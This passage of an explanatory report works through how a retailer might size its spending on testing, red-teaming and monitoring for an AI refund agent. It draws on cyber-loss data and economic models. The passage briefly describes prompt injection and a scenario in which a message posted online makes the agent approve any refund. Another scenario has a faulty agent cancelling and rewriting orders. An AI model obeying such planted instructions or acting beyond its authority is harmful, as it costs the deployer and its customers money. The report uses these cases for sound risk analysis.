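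Expected loss is the failure probability times the *mean* loss, so using the median gives the wrong budget, even though the median is stable and describes what usually happens. Suppose the retailer keeps its 20% failure probability, the first $100,000 of spending still halves it, and the median loss is $200,000. If L is the median, the Gordon–Loeb formula gives a budget of zero. If L is the mean, the best budget is $72,000 for σ = 2 and $500,000 for σ = 3.

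Published figures can therefore differ widely without either being wrong. *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, a guide from the security firm mnemonic, reports that Cyentia's newer study of losses from 2015 to 2024 puts the most likely loss at $603,000, compared with $4.4 million from IBM. Cyentia's figure is a typical value and covers mostly direct costs, while IBM's is an average that includes lost business.

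### How AI failures differ

AI systems can fail without being attacked, so a cost study that covers only attacks leaves out failures such as unreliable outputs. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, attributes 20% of them to a lack of capability or robustness, the largest single category. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 cases added to the public AI Incident Database between May and November 2025. It attributed 27% to unreliable outputs and 61% to misuse.

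The loss from an AI failure also grows with use, more predictably than security losses do. The cost of a large breach has little to do with how many people it affects. In CISA's list, Yahoo's 2013 breach affected about a billion people and cost $16 million, while the health insurer Anthem's affected 79 million and cost $375.5 million. An agent that makes wrong payments loses money on each one. If it wrongly approves one refund request in 100, at $400 each, then 1,000 requests a month cost $4,000 and 100,000 cost $400,000. The loss also depends on what the agent is authorised to do. A chatbot that can only talk may commit the company to a bad promise, but staff can still contest or correct it. If an agent can make payments, the money has already gone out by the time somebody reads the conversation.

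One fault can also strike many deployers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) offers a simple formula for this kind of risk, where several firms' agents rely on the same software service and any of them can disrupt it:

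q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

Here q is the probability of a common loss, X is the total misdirected activity by all the firms' agents, and ξ is the rate at which such activity causes disruption for everyone. If ξX is 0.1, the probability is 9.5%. If X triples, the probability rises to 26%, even for a firm whose own agent has behaved perfectly. The formula assumes that incidents arrive independently and is not based on data. For a sense of scale, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated in 2018 that an outage of three to six days at the largest cloud providers would cost the US between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. CISA, which reports the estimate, notes that such scenarios are extreme by design and should not be the baseline for a cost–benefit analysis.

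Some harm is slow, and some never comes to light. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* found few cases of bias or of drift (a gradual decline in a system's performance), and suggests that companies keep these failures to themselves. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gathered 50 failures of language models in commercial use, but only 36 came from public records. The other 14 are synthetic composites of anonymised company cases. Delay is expensive even in security, where firms look for breaches. According to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, companies took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones. An AI agent that overpays a little on every tenth order might run for longer than the average breach, because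 no customer has a reason to complain.

Liability for AI failures is unsettled. *Moffatt* did not decide the supplier's share, and a small-claims decision binds few other courts. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst cases have become much more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. A company that deploys an agent today has to guess how courts will treat kinds of failure they have not yet seen. Insurance premiums might otherwise help it estimate that risk, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies.

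Finally, models change faster than loss records build up. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows 64-fold in two years, so loss records from two years ago describe systems that did much smaller jobs with much less authority. They conclude that insurers cannot follow their usual method of offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data improve. They want insurers to rely on tests of the agent itself instead. Such tests would also suit a deployer, though the lead author's employer underwrites AI risk and would gain from a market built on them.

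### AI loss figures for 2025 and 2026

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon Institute, which runs the study for IBM, examined 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

"AI-enabled" here means that the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people with deepfakes or to run malware. The victim may not have used any AI, so the $6 million does not measure the cost of a company's own AI system failing. It is also unclear how much of the extra $1 million AI caused, because 62% of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, including banks, and a breach in financial services cost $6.3 million on average.

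IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also covers attacks on companies' own AI models and applications, which are closer to the retailer's problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as the planted comment in a support ticket. These attacks cost $5.89 million on average. Model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million. Only about 120 of the 602 organisations reported attacks on their AI, and each type of attack accounts for a fraction of those, so a single expensive breach could change either average substantially.

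IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains how Ponemon calculated the previous year's figures. Its researchers interviewed people at 600 breached organisations, asked them to mark their costs on a number line, and added an estimate for lost customers. The sample was not random, so IBM gives no margins of error, and it believes that firms with mature security programmes were over-represented. The study also left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records. Excluding these unusual cases makes the average more stable, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they account for most of the total cost. IBM sells security products and advertises some of them on the page with the prompt-injection figure.

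EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* includes failures that did not involve an attacker. It reported that 99% of the companies surveyed had lost money to AI-related risks, and nearly two-thirds had lost more than $1 million. EY's "conservative" estimate of the average loss was $4.4 million. EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025. All of them had some responsibility for AI and worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue (Insurance Journal, 2025).

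The $4.4 million is each company's total across all kinds of AI risk, so it cannot serve as the cost of one failure. The most common risks were breaches of AI regulations (57% of companies), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). An executive could reasonably count higher electricity use as harm to sustainability goals, though it has little to do with whether a system behaves as it should. The executives' judgement of AI risk also looks shaky, since only 12% could match the right controls to all five risks EY gave them. EY sells advice and assurance on AI. Still, for a company with $1 billion in revenue, $4.4 million is 0.44% of revenue, which is in line with the large cyber incidents.

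Incident databases have no such commercial interest, but they rarely give sums of money. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. Malicious actors caused 567 of them, and 314 (21%) were failures or limitations of AI systems. The tracker rates each incident's severity on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and adding them up does not give a cost in dollars. The databases also leave out systems that ran all year without a failure, so organisations cannot use them to estimate the probability of failure either.

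Single cases with a confirmed sum are the most solid evidence, but there are few of them for AI. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers and each had won the same damages as Moffatt, the total would have been about C$651,000, before legal and staff costs. Many more costs are documented for security incidents. CISA's lists, which add up partial figures from public sources, give costs of $100,000 for an incident at Anderson County in Tennessee, $1 million for one at the city of Allentown in Pennsylvania, and $26 million for one at the Maricopa County colleges in Arizona.

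*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, also borrows from neighbouring fields to estimate losses. Its loss scale runs from small customer-service disputes, through software outages costing hundreds of millions of dollars, to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. Of the 10,037 public cyber incidents checked for the paper, all but one matched a type of loss in its framework. This supports its list of ways an agent can lose money, but the paper states that agents need not fail as often as cyber incidents occur.

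### Choi's model: loss depends on the authority given to the AI

The loss figures above treat L as a fact about the world that a company has to discover. In part, though, the company chooses it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon–Loeb model to a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)D − D²/2 − [D/(D + d)] × λDθ − d

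The symbols are:

- D is how widely the firm deploys the AI, and d is its security spending.
- θ is the AI's capability, and μ is how ready the organisation is to make good use of it.
- λ is how damaging a breach is for each unit of deployment and authority. Good access controls and firm limits on what a system can reach make it smaller.

The first two terms are the AI's benefit, which grows with deployment but at a falling rate. The third is the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach, D/(D + d), multiplied by the damage if one happens, λDθ. In the model, damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms get value from a better system by giving it more authority, through more data, more connected tools and more decisions to make alone.

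For a given deployment, the best spending is

d = D(√(λθ) − 1)

if λθ is more than 1, and zero otherwise. This is the Gordon–Loeb formula for class I with β = 1, when v is 1, the loss is λDθ and α is 1/D. So wider deployment does two things at once: it raises the loss and makes each dollar of protection less productive.

After choosing d, the firm can work out the best deployment. When λθ is more than 1, it is

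D = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Without any risk, it would be θ + μ. The table gives its value for μ = 2, with a high loss level (λ = 2.25) and a lower one (λ = 1), in abstract units.

| Capability (θ) | Best deployment with no risk | Best deployment, λ = 2.25 | Security spending, λ = 2.25 | Best deployment, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

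At the high loss level, a firm whose AI becomes more than twice as capable should deploy it a quarter less and spend almost twice as much on security. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It occurs when λ is above 1 and lasts until capability exceeds λ, after which the productivity gain grows faster than the cost of containing the system. Even at θ = 4, the firm in the table earns no more than it did at θ = 1, so a firm in that position could sensibly refuse an upgrade.

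The paradox depends on the assumption that authority rises with capability. Choi applies the model only to firms that meet this condition, and accepts that no survey has measured the link directly. The supporting evidence is suggestive. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. If a firm upgrades its AI model but leaves the permissions unchanged, the damage does not grow with capability and the paradox weakens or disappears.

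Choi models breaches, so the formula for their probability does not apply to mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. The damage term still applies, because a wrong decision costs more when the agent can act on it, whatever caused the mistake. The retailer therefore needs to settle what the agent may do before estimating L. An agent that can refund $50 and one that can rewrite a business customer's contract have different values of L, even if they run on the same model.

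### A loss range for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer sells $500 million of goods a year and its agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, worth $400 each on average. The agent's exposure is then $4 million a month, but *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns against treating exposure as a loss. It distinguishes the money at risk, the decisions a failure affects, the decisions that cause harm, and the incremental loss, which is what the company loses beyond what it would have lost without the AI. That comparison is easy to forget, but it matters because human staff also approve refunds they shouldn't.

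**A slow leak.** After a change to its instructions, the agent wrongly approves 5% of requests, or 500 a month. Staff used to get 1% wrong, or 100 a month, so the agent adds 400 errors a month, which cost $160,000. Nobody notices for six months, by which time the retailer has lost $960,000. It then spends $640,000 finding and correcting the errors, and $400,000 on goodwill payments to customers whose refunds it has to reverse. The total cost is $2 million.

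Somebody discovers a message that makes the agent approve any refund and posts it online. Over a long weekend, the agent pays 4,000 false refunds averaging $1,500 to business accounts, or $6 million. The retailer recovers a quarter, leaving a loss of $4.5 million. The investigation costs $1.5 million, claims from customers whose accounts the fraudsters used cost $2 million, and lost business costs another $2 million, bringing the total to $10 million.

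**A fault in the underlying model.** The provider updates the model just before the busiest season, and the agent, which can also change orders, starts cancelling and rewriting business customers' orders. Wrong credits and repeat deliveries cost $12 million. The retailer has to restrict ordering for weeks and loses the $20 million it would have made on $50 million of sales. Claims from business customers cost $13 million, and investigation, legal work and rebuilding cost $5 million. The total is $50 million. Other retailers have the same fault at the same time, so outside help is scarce and expensive.

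The retailer then has to judge how likely each scenario is, given that a serious failure happens at all:

| Scenario | Loss | Share of serious failures | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | $2 million | 50% | $1 million |
| Trick that spreads | $10 million | 40% | $4 million |
| Fault in the underlying model | $50 million | 10% | $5 million |

The average is $10 million, the figure that the retailer has used so far. Half of all serious failures would cost only $2 million, and the rarest scenario, at $50 million, accounts for half of the average. As a rough check, $2 million is 0.4% of the retailer's yearly sales, which is about the middle of CISA's 12 large incidents. The $50 million scenario is 10% of sales, and only one of the 12 incidents cost its company a larger share, the one at the dating site Ashley Madison, at nearly 12%. The range is therefore plausible,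 though its top end is severe.

The shares are guesses, and the model fault's 10% is the hardest to defend. Where nobody has a credible distribution of losses, *R-BED* recommends that the company report the severe case as a stressed loss, with its assumptions and without a probability, and ask whether it could withstand that loss. The Gordon–Loeb formula needs a probability, so the retailer should at least try other shares. If the model fault makes up 5% of serious failures and the slow leak 55%, the average loss falls to $7.6 million and the best assurance budget falls from $347,000 to $290,000. If the shares are 20% and 40%, the loss rises to $14.8 million and the budget to $444,000. Raising the model fault's share fourfold, from 5% to 20%, therefore raises the budget by about half.

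Limits on the agent's authority reduce the range of possible losses. Suppose the retailer caps the number of orders the agent may change in a day, and this halves the cost of the worst scenario to $25 million. The average loss falls to $7.5 million, and the expected loss falls from $2 million a year to $1.5 million before the retailer spends anything on testing. The best assurance budget also falls, to about $287,000, because there is less loss to prevent.

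## What cybersecurity shows about whether protection works

The retailer now has a range for its loss but no evidence for α, the productivity of spending, which the example set at 1 per $100,000. Security researchers have tried to measure the equivalent number by comparing the protection firms bought with the incidents they suffered. In the raw comparisons, firms that bought more protection often appear to suffer more incidents.

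### Why protected firms report more incidents

In survey data from Israel, each additional security measure a firm used was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance that it had dealt with a cyber incident that year. Firms with all six of the most basic measures had a 9.5-percentage-point higher chance than the rest. Both figures control for firm size, industry and internet use.

Firms with more protection can report more incidents even when protection works, because risky firms and recent victims buy more of it. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are breached in January and buy a perfect defence in February, while the other 80 buy nothing and have no incidents. A survey in December would find that every protected firm had an incident that year and no unprotected firm did.

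The same pattern has appeared with AI. Sukharevsky, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, observes that the organisations gaining most from AI report both more negative consequences and more work to reduce the risks than their peers. Sukharevsky thinks this is probably because they use AI in critical work that needs close monitoring.

Adding more control variables doesn't solve the problem. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2025) analysed 8,377 Canadian firms and included dozens of characteristics at once. None of the specific protective technologies, from anti-malware software to access controls, had a significant link with incidents. Large firms, firms in certain industries and firms that kept confidential data in the cloud had more incidents. The data can't show whether the protections did nothing or whether their benefit was hidden because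 incidents prompted firms to buy them.

### The Israeli study

One way to test whether protection works is to find an instrumental variable, something that pushes some firms to adopt more protection but has no other connection with their incidents. If those firms have fewer incidents, the protection must be the reason. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a government directive as its instrumental variable.

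The data come from a survey that Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate ran in 2020 and 2021. It went to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, outside agriculture, finance, education and health. Answering was compulsory, and 2,020 firms responded. The survey asked whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months, which of 20 security measures they used, and whether they knew of the Directorate's June 2017 guidance and had implemented it.

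Gandal and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 384 of which had implemented it in full. The average firm used 15 of the 20 measures, and 37% used all six basic ones: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The guidance came out at least 18 months before the period in which the survey counted incidents, so firms that followed it promptly had the measures in place by then.

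With other characteristics held equal, firms that implemented the guidance had 1.24 more measures than other firms, and their chance of an incident was about 5.8 points lower. If the extra measures caused the whole gap, each one lowered the chance by 5.8/1.24, or 4.7 points, whereas the raw figure was an increase of 2.3 points.

The firms that implemented the guidance were also 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic measures. Dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives a combined effect of 38 points for the six measures.

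Adopting all six measures cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue and use e-commerce and cloud services. For large firms using cloud services, having 18 measures instead of 13 cuts it from 81% to 58%.

Firms with all six basic measures have 18 measures on average and the others have 13, so these two results describe roughly the same difference between firms. Firms that followed the guidance also had extra measures beyond the six, and if those helped at all, 38 points is too high an estimate of the effect of the six alone.

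### How far to trust it

The 38-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 22 points and a 90% confidence interval from about 2 to 74 points. The p-value is 0.09, so the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if the firm had to handle them. A strong password policy doesn't stop anyone from attempting an attack, so the effect on successful breaches could be larger than the effect on this count. It could also be smaller if the basic measures mostly stop crude attacks that would have done no damage. The survey included a question about harm, but only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any, and Gandal and colleagues could not analyse it. Their result therefore covers how often firms have incidents, but not how much harm the incidents do.

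The biggest doubt is about the instrument, which is whether a firm follows the guidance, because firms chose this themselves. Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the measures a firm adopts. That is hard to accept in full, because a vigilant firm probably also installs updates sooner and reads its alerts, and a count of measures includes neither. If so, the estimate overstates how much a less vigilant firm would gain from adopting the same measures.

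They do discuss a different flaw, that some firms may have followed the guidance because of a recent incident. This would make protection look less effective than it is, so they call their estimate conservative. But their argument doesn't account for vigilance, which makes protection look more effective than it is.

### Hospitals and insurance claims

Studies without an instrument have had more trouble measuring the effect of protection. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) matched more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches. If this were only because breaches prompted purchases, the pattern should have disappeared when the study compared one year's technology with later years' breaches, but it hardly changed.

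Angst and colleagues think that many hospitals adopt technology for show instead of building it into daily work. Among the hospitals they classed as adopting for show, the likelihood of a breach rose steeply over the years, while among the others it levelled off after 2006. The explanation is plausible, but their statistical model grouped the hospitals by how their breaches changed over time, so some difference between the groups was bound to appear.

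Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, got a more encouraging result by separating security that hospitals bought before a breach from security they bought in response to one. According to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, the sample was 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Each extra unit of spending before a breach was associated with a 4% lower rate of breaches, compared with 0.2% for spending in response to one, which is indistinguishable from zero. When hospitals were under legal pressure to invest, the benefit of early spending shrank to about 1%. Hospitals that spend early may simply be better run. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend heavily on the model.

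Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies counted breaches. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with a breach, while Angst and colleagues found 515 because they treated a breach at a hospital group as a breach at every hospital in it.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of which security controls work, 11 of them from industry. The strongest predictor of incidents was attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, such as open network ports. How quickly a firm installs security updates came second. Data from the insurance broker Marsh give an idea of the sizes. They compare how often firms without a control made an insurance claim with how often firms with it did:

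| Control | Claims without it, as a multiple of claims with it |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off what attackers can reach) | 5.58 |
| Tight control of powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

These ratios are raw comparisons, so part of each reflects how careful the firms are in general rather than the effect of the control. In Microsoft's data, multi-factor authentication cut the risk to an individual account by 99%, yet it came last of the 11 controls Marsh tested across whole organisations. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* suggests this is because firms roll it out inconsistently, and concludes that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell, but that is less of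 a worry because an IT team can take the best-supported steps using free public advice.

Giving an AI agent less authority, such as fewer connected tools and lower refund limits, is the closest match to reducing an attack surface. The security evidence is a reason to try this before buying more tests, though nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for agents.

### Turning a result into α

In the Gordon–Loeb model's class I with β = 1, spending z divides the failure probability by αz + 1. For the six basic measures,

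αz + 1 = 80/42, so αz ≈ 0.9.

If the package costs $100,000 a year, α is about 0.9 per $100,000, close to the retailer's assumption of 1.

The survey did not collect data on what the measures cost, so the $100,000 is also an assumption. Kwon and Johnson's price estimates give a rough check. Antivirus, encryption and user authentication, the nearest matches to three of the six measures, came to about $222 per user for three years, or $74 a year. At that price, $100,000 covers about 1,350 users, roughly the size of the large firms in the Israeli survey. The price excludes staff time spent keeping systems up to date, so the true cost is probably higher and α lower.

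The table shows what other interpretations of the evidence would mean for the retailer if every package cost $100,000 and the initial expected loss were still $2 million a year. One is based on *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which compared 15 organisations before and after they changed their controls and found 35% fewer incidents on average. The comparison had no control group, and an organisation that seeks help after a bad year will often have fewer incidents the next year anyway.

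| Evidence | Change in risk | α per $100,000 | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, six basic measures | 80% to 42% | 0.9 | $360,000 |
| Same, weak end of the 90% interval | 80% to 78% | 0.02 | $0 |
| Same, strong end of the 90% interval | 80% to 6% | 13 | $117,000 |
| Israel, 18 measures instead of 13 | 81% to 58% | 0.4 | $458,000 |
| Before-and-after comparison | 35% fewer incidents | 0.54 | $424,000 |

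The central estimates give budgets within about $100,000 of each other. The interval around the best study's estimate gives a much wider range of budgets, and if protection is only as effective as the low end of that interval, the retailer should spend nothing.

Using α this way also assumes that the result carries over to a firm with a different starting risk. Gandal and colleagues estimated that the six measures lower the chance of an incident by 38 percentage points for every firm. For a small firm with low revenue and little internet presence, their model predicts a 26% chance without the measures and an impossible minus 12% with them. The retailer starts at 20%, so subtracting 38 points would give it a negative probability too. It has to use the ratio 42/80 instead and assume that protection reduces risk proportionally.

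The choice of formula matters just as much. Under the class II formula, the fall from 80% to 42% implies an α of about 2.9 per $100,000. At that value, the same spending would cut the retailer's 20% risk to 0.2%. That figure is not credible, but the Israeli result fits both formulas equally well.

The calibration also assumes that protection doesn't change the size of the loss and that serious incidents fall at the same rate as minor ones. For the retailer, it further assumes that a dollar spent on AI assurance achieves about as much as a dollar spent on security, for which there is no evidence.

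### Evidence for AI assurance in 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to link what organisations spend on AI assurance to the AI incidents they later suffer. The closest evidence is about medical devices, because US regulators publish approvals and recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this gap disappeared when they adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges (1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%) largely overlap.

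*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link among 950 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The second figure may have more to do with how many units those companies sell and how closely people watch them than with how well they test. Neither study had data on spending. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since better monitoring can lead to more of them.

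*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a study of AI incidents in general, can't show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because every organisation in its sample had one. It examined 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, of which internal monitoring had caught only 24. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders had found. Much of that gap follows from the method, because Mumtaz and colleagues used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of compliance. They also acknowledge that incidents which firms catch and fix early may never become public.

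A proper study would need to include organisations both with and without incidents. For each one, it would need dated records of spending on testing, red-teaming and monitoring before the period in which incidents are counted. It would also need to know how much work the organisation's AI systems handled, what they had authority to do, and the cost of each incident.

The incidents are hard to count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions include near misses and others don't. There is also no agreed rule on whether one fault that hits many deployments is one incident or many, a question which divided the hospital studies too. Automatic logs would not be enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

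New laws will help only a little. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and New York has adopted California's definition. These laws probably wouldn't cover a refund agent that loses $160,000 a month.

The study would also have to be large. It would need about 400 organisations to distinguish a 20% yearly chance of failure from a 10% chance, even if half were randomly assigned the extra assurance. With an instrument as weak as the Israeli guidance, which raised adoption of the basic measures by only 15 percentage points, it would need about 17,000.

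The retailer can learn something about its own agent without waiting for that study. It could send a random half of its 10,000 monthly refund requests through a new check. If the check cuts wrong approvals from 1% to 0.5%, the retailer should see about 25 in that half and 50 in the other, a difference just large enough to detect. If checking every request would cost $50,000 a year, halving the errors means an α of 2 per $100,000. That figure would apply to the slow leak but not to the trick that spreads or the fault in the underlying model, which are unlikely to turn up in a month of ordinary requests.

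## Dividing the money between testing, red-teaming and monitoring

The Gordon–Loeb formula treats everything the retailer could buy as the same kind of protection and gives one figure for it, about $347,000 a year. But testing and red-teaming bring benefits by changing decisions, while monitoring does so by shortening failures that have already begun. The retailer has to calculate the benefit of each separately before it can compare them.

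### What a test is worth

Suppose a company is about to launch an AI system, and the launch is worth $5 million. There is a 10% chance that the system has a fault that would cost $30 million. The company can remove the fault beforehand, by fixing the system or delaying the launch, for $4 million. If it launches without checking, it earns $5 million − 0.10 × $30 million = $2 million on average. If it pays the $4 million as a precaution, it earns $1 million. Without more information, it should launch without the precaution.

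Now suppose the company can buy a test that catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. The company fixes the system after an alarm and launches it after a pass.

| Outcome | Probability | Profit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, and the test catches it | 8% | $1 million | $0.08 million |
| Fault, and the test misses it | 2% | −$25 million | −$0.50 million |
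| No fault, but a false alarm | 4.5% | $1 million | $0.045 million |
| No fault, and a pass | 85.5% | $5 million | $4.275 million |

The average profit rises from $2 million to $3.9 million, so the company should pay up to $1.9 million for the test. This increase is the test's value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if people made the best use of it.

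When the company would otherwise launch, a short formula gives the same answer:

pd(L − F) − (1 − p)fF

Here p is the probability of a fault, d the share of faults that the test catches, L the loss, F the cost of the fix and f the false-alarm rate. Each fault caught saves $26 million, and each false alarm wastes $4 million. If the test catches only 40% of faults, it is worth $0.86 million. If it catches less than about 7%, an alarm is so likely to be false that the company should ignore it, and the test is worth nothing.

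Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.10 × $26 million = $2.6 million. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a method for choosing which AI trials to fund, uses this kind of figure only as a ceiling and then considers what the proposed trial could teach. It recommends against funding a trial that costs more than that information is worth, unless someone can name another reason to run it.

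The test is worth the full $1.9 million only if managers act on every alarm. If they act on half the alarms, it is worth $0.95 million, and if the company would launch even after an alarm, it is worth nothing. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove more generally, in *Reliability of AI Agents*, that an evaluation of any size has no value if repairs cannot respond to what it finds. They conclude that a firm cannot judge its evaluation budget and its repair budget separately.

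A test's value also depends on how undecided the company was beforehand. The table keeps the test the same (80% of faults caught, 5% false alarms) and changes only the probability of a fault.

| Probability of a fault | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | $0.01 million |
| 10% | Launch | $1.9 million |
| 13.3% | Either | $2.6 million |
| 30% | Fix | $1.1 million |
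| 50% | Fix | $0 |

The test is worth most when the chance of a fault before testing is 13.3%, because launching and fixing are then equally good. If that chance is 50%, a system that passes still has a 17% chance of a fault, so the company would pay for the fix anyway. Testers are therefore most useful on systems that people inside the company disagree about.

Tests can also be worth their cost by showing which model to buy. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) describes an operator that divides requests among several models, and values the missing information about their quality at roughly $35,000. With better information the operator spends more on models, because it can see which of the expensive ones are worth the price.

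### What a passed test proves

A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence than most people expect. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a system that handles a million requests a month, and test conversations that cost $2 each to run and score, the rule works out as follows.

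| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a month at that rate | Cases needed, with no failures | Cost of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | $600,000 |

A heavily used system that passes 300 tests without a mistake may still fail thousands of times in its first month, because 300 clean tests show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the company needs about 470 tests to support the same 1% limit.

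Whether the extra testing in the next row is worth the money depends on what a failure costs. If each failure is a wrong refund of $400, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents at most 90 failures a month, which saves at most $432,000 a year. The extra cases cost $540,000, and the company would have to run them again after every change of model. For ordinary mistakes of this size, it is cheaper to test for the 1-in-10,000 rate and catch the remaining failures in use, since the live system handles 300,000 requests in nine days anyway.

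The rule requires independent cases, which test writers seldom produce. Suppose 300 cases consist of 30 situations, each worded ten ways, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. They carry about as much information as 55 independent cases, so the limit rises from 1% to more than 5%. The cases must also resemble real use, so the limit doesn't hold against attackers, who search for rare inputs that work.

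### How long a result lasts

Test results also become outdated. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches for faults such as interruptions, delays and frozen video. The agent's reliability changed even between the firm's recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast based on the last score was as large as the biggest change any update had made. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden shifts, but it suggests that a test from last quarter is a poor guide to the agent's current reliability.

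They also derive how often to test. When sampling error is small, the best interval between batches is

h = √(2c/(κq))

where c is the cost of a batch, q measures how fast the agent drifts, and κ converts uncertainty about the agent into money. The product κq is the amount that each further week without a test adds to the weekly expected loss. If a batch costs the retailer $5,000 and κq is $100, it should test every ten weeks, which costs $26,000 a year. If the agent drifts four times as fast, it should test every five weeks. Continuous testing makes sense only when tests are nearly free or the agent changes very quickly.

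Some of the money has to go on checking the reviewers. Two people who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average, more than the agent's whole improvement over the period (0.53). The raw scores stopped rising when the stricter reviewer joined, so a manager reading them would have concluded that the agent had stopped improving. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this only because one reviewer had scored every batch. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which gave the firm an outside check. Neither the scores nor the tickets show that evaluation caused the improvement, because there was no unevaluated agent to compare.

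### Red-teaming and its diminishing returns

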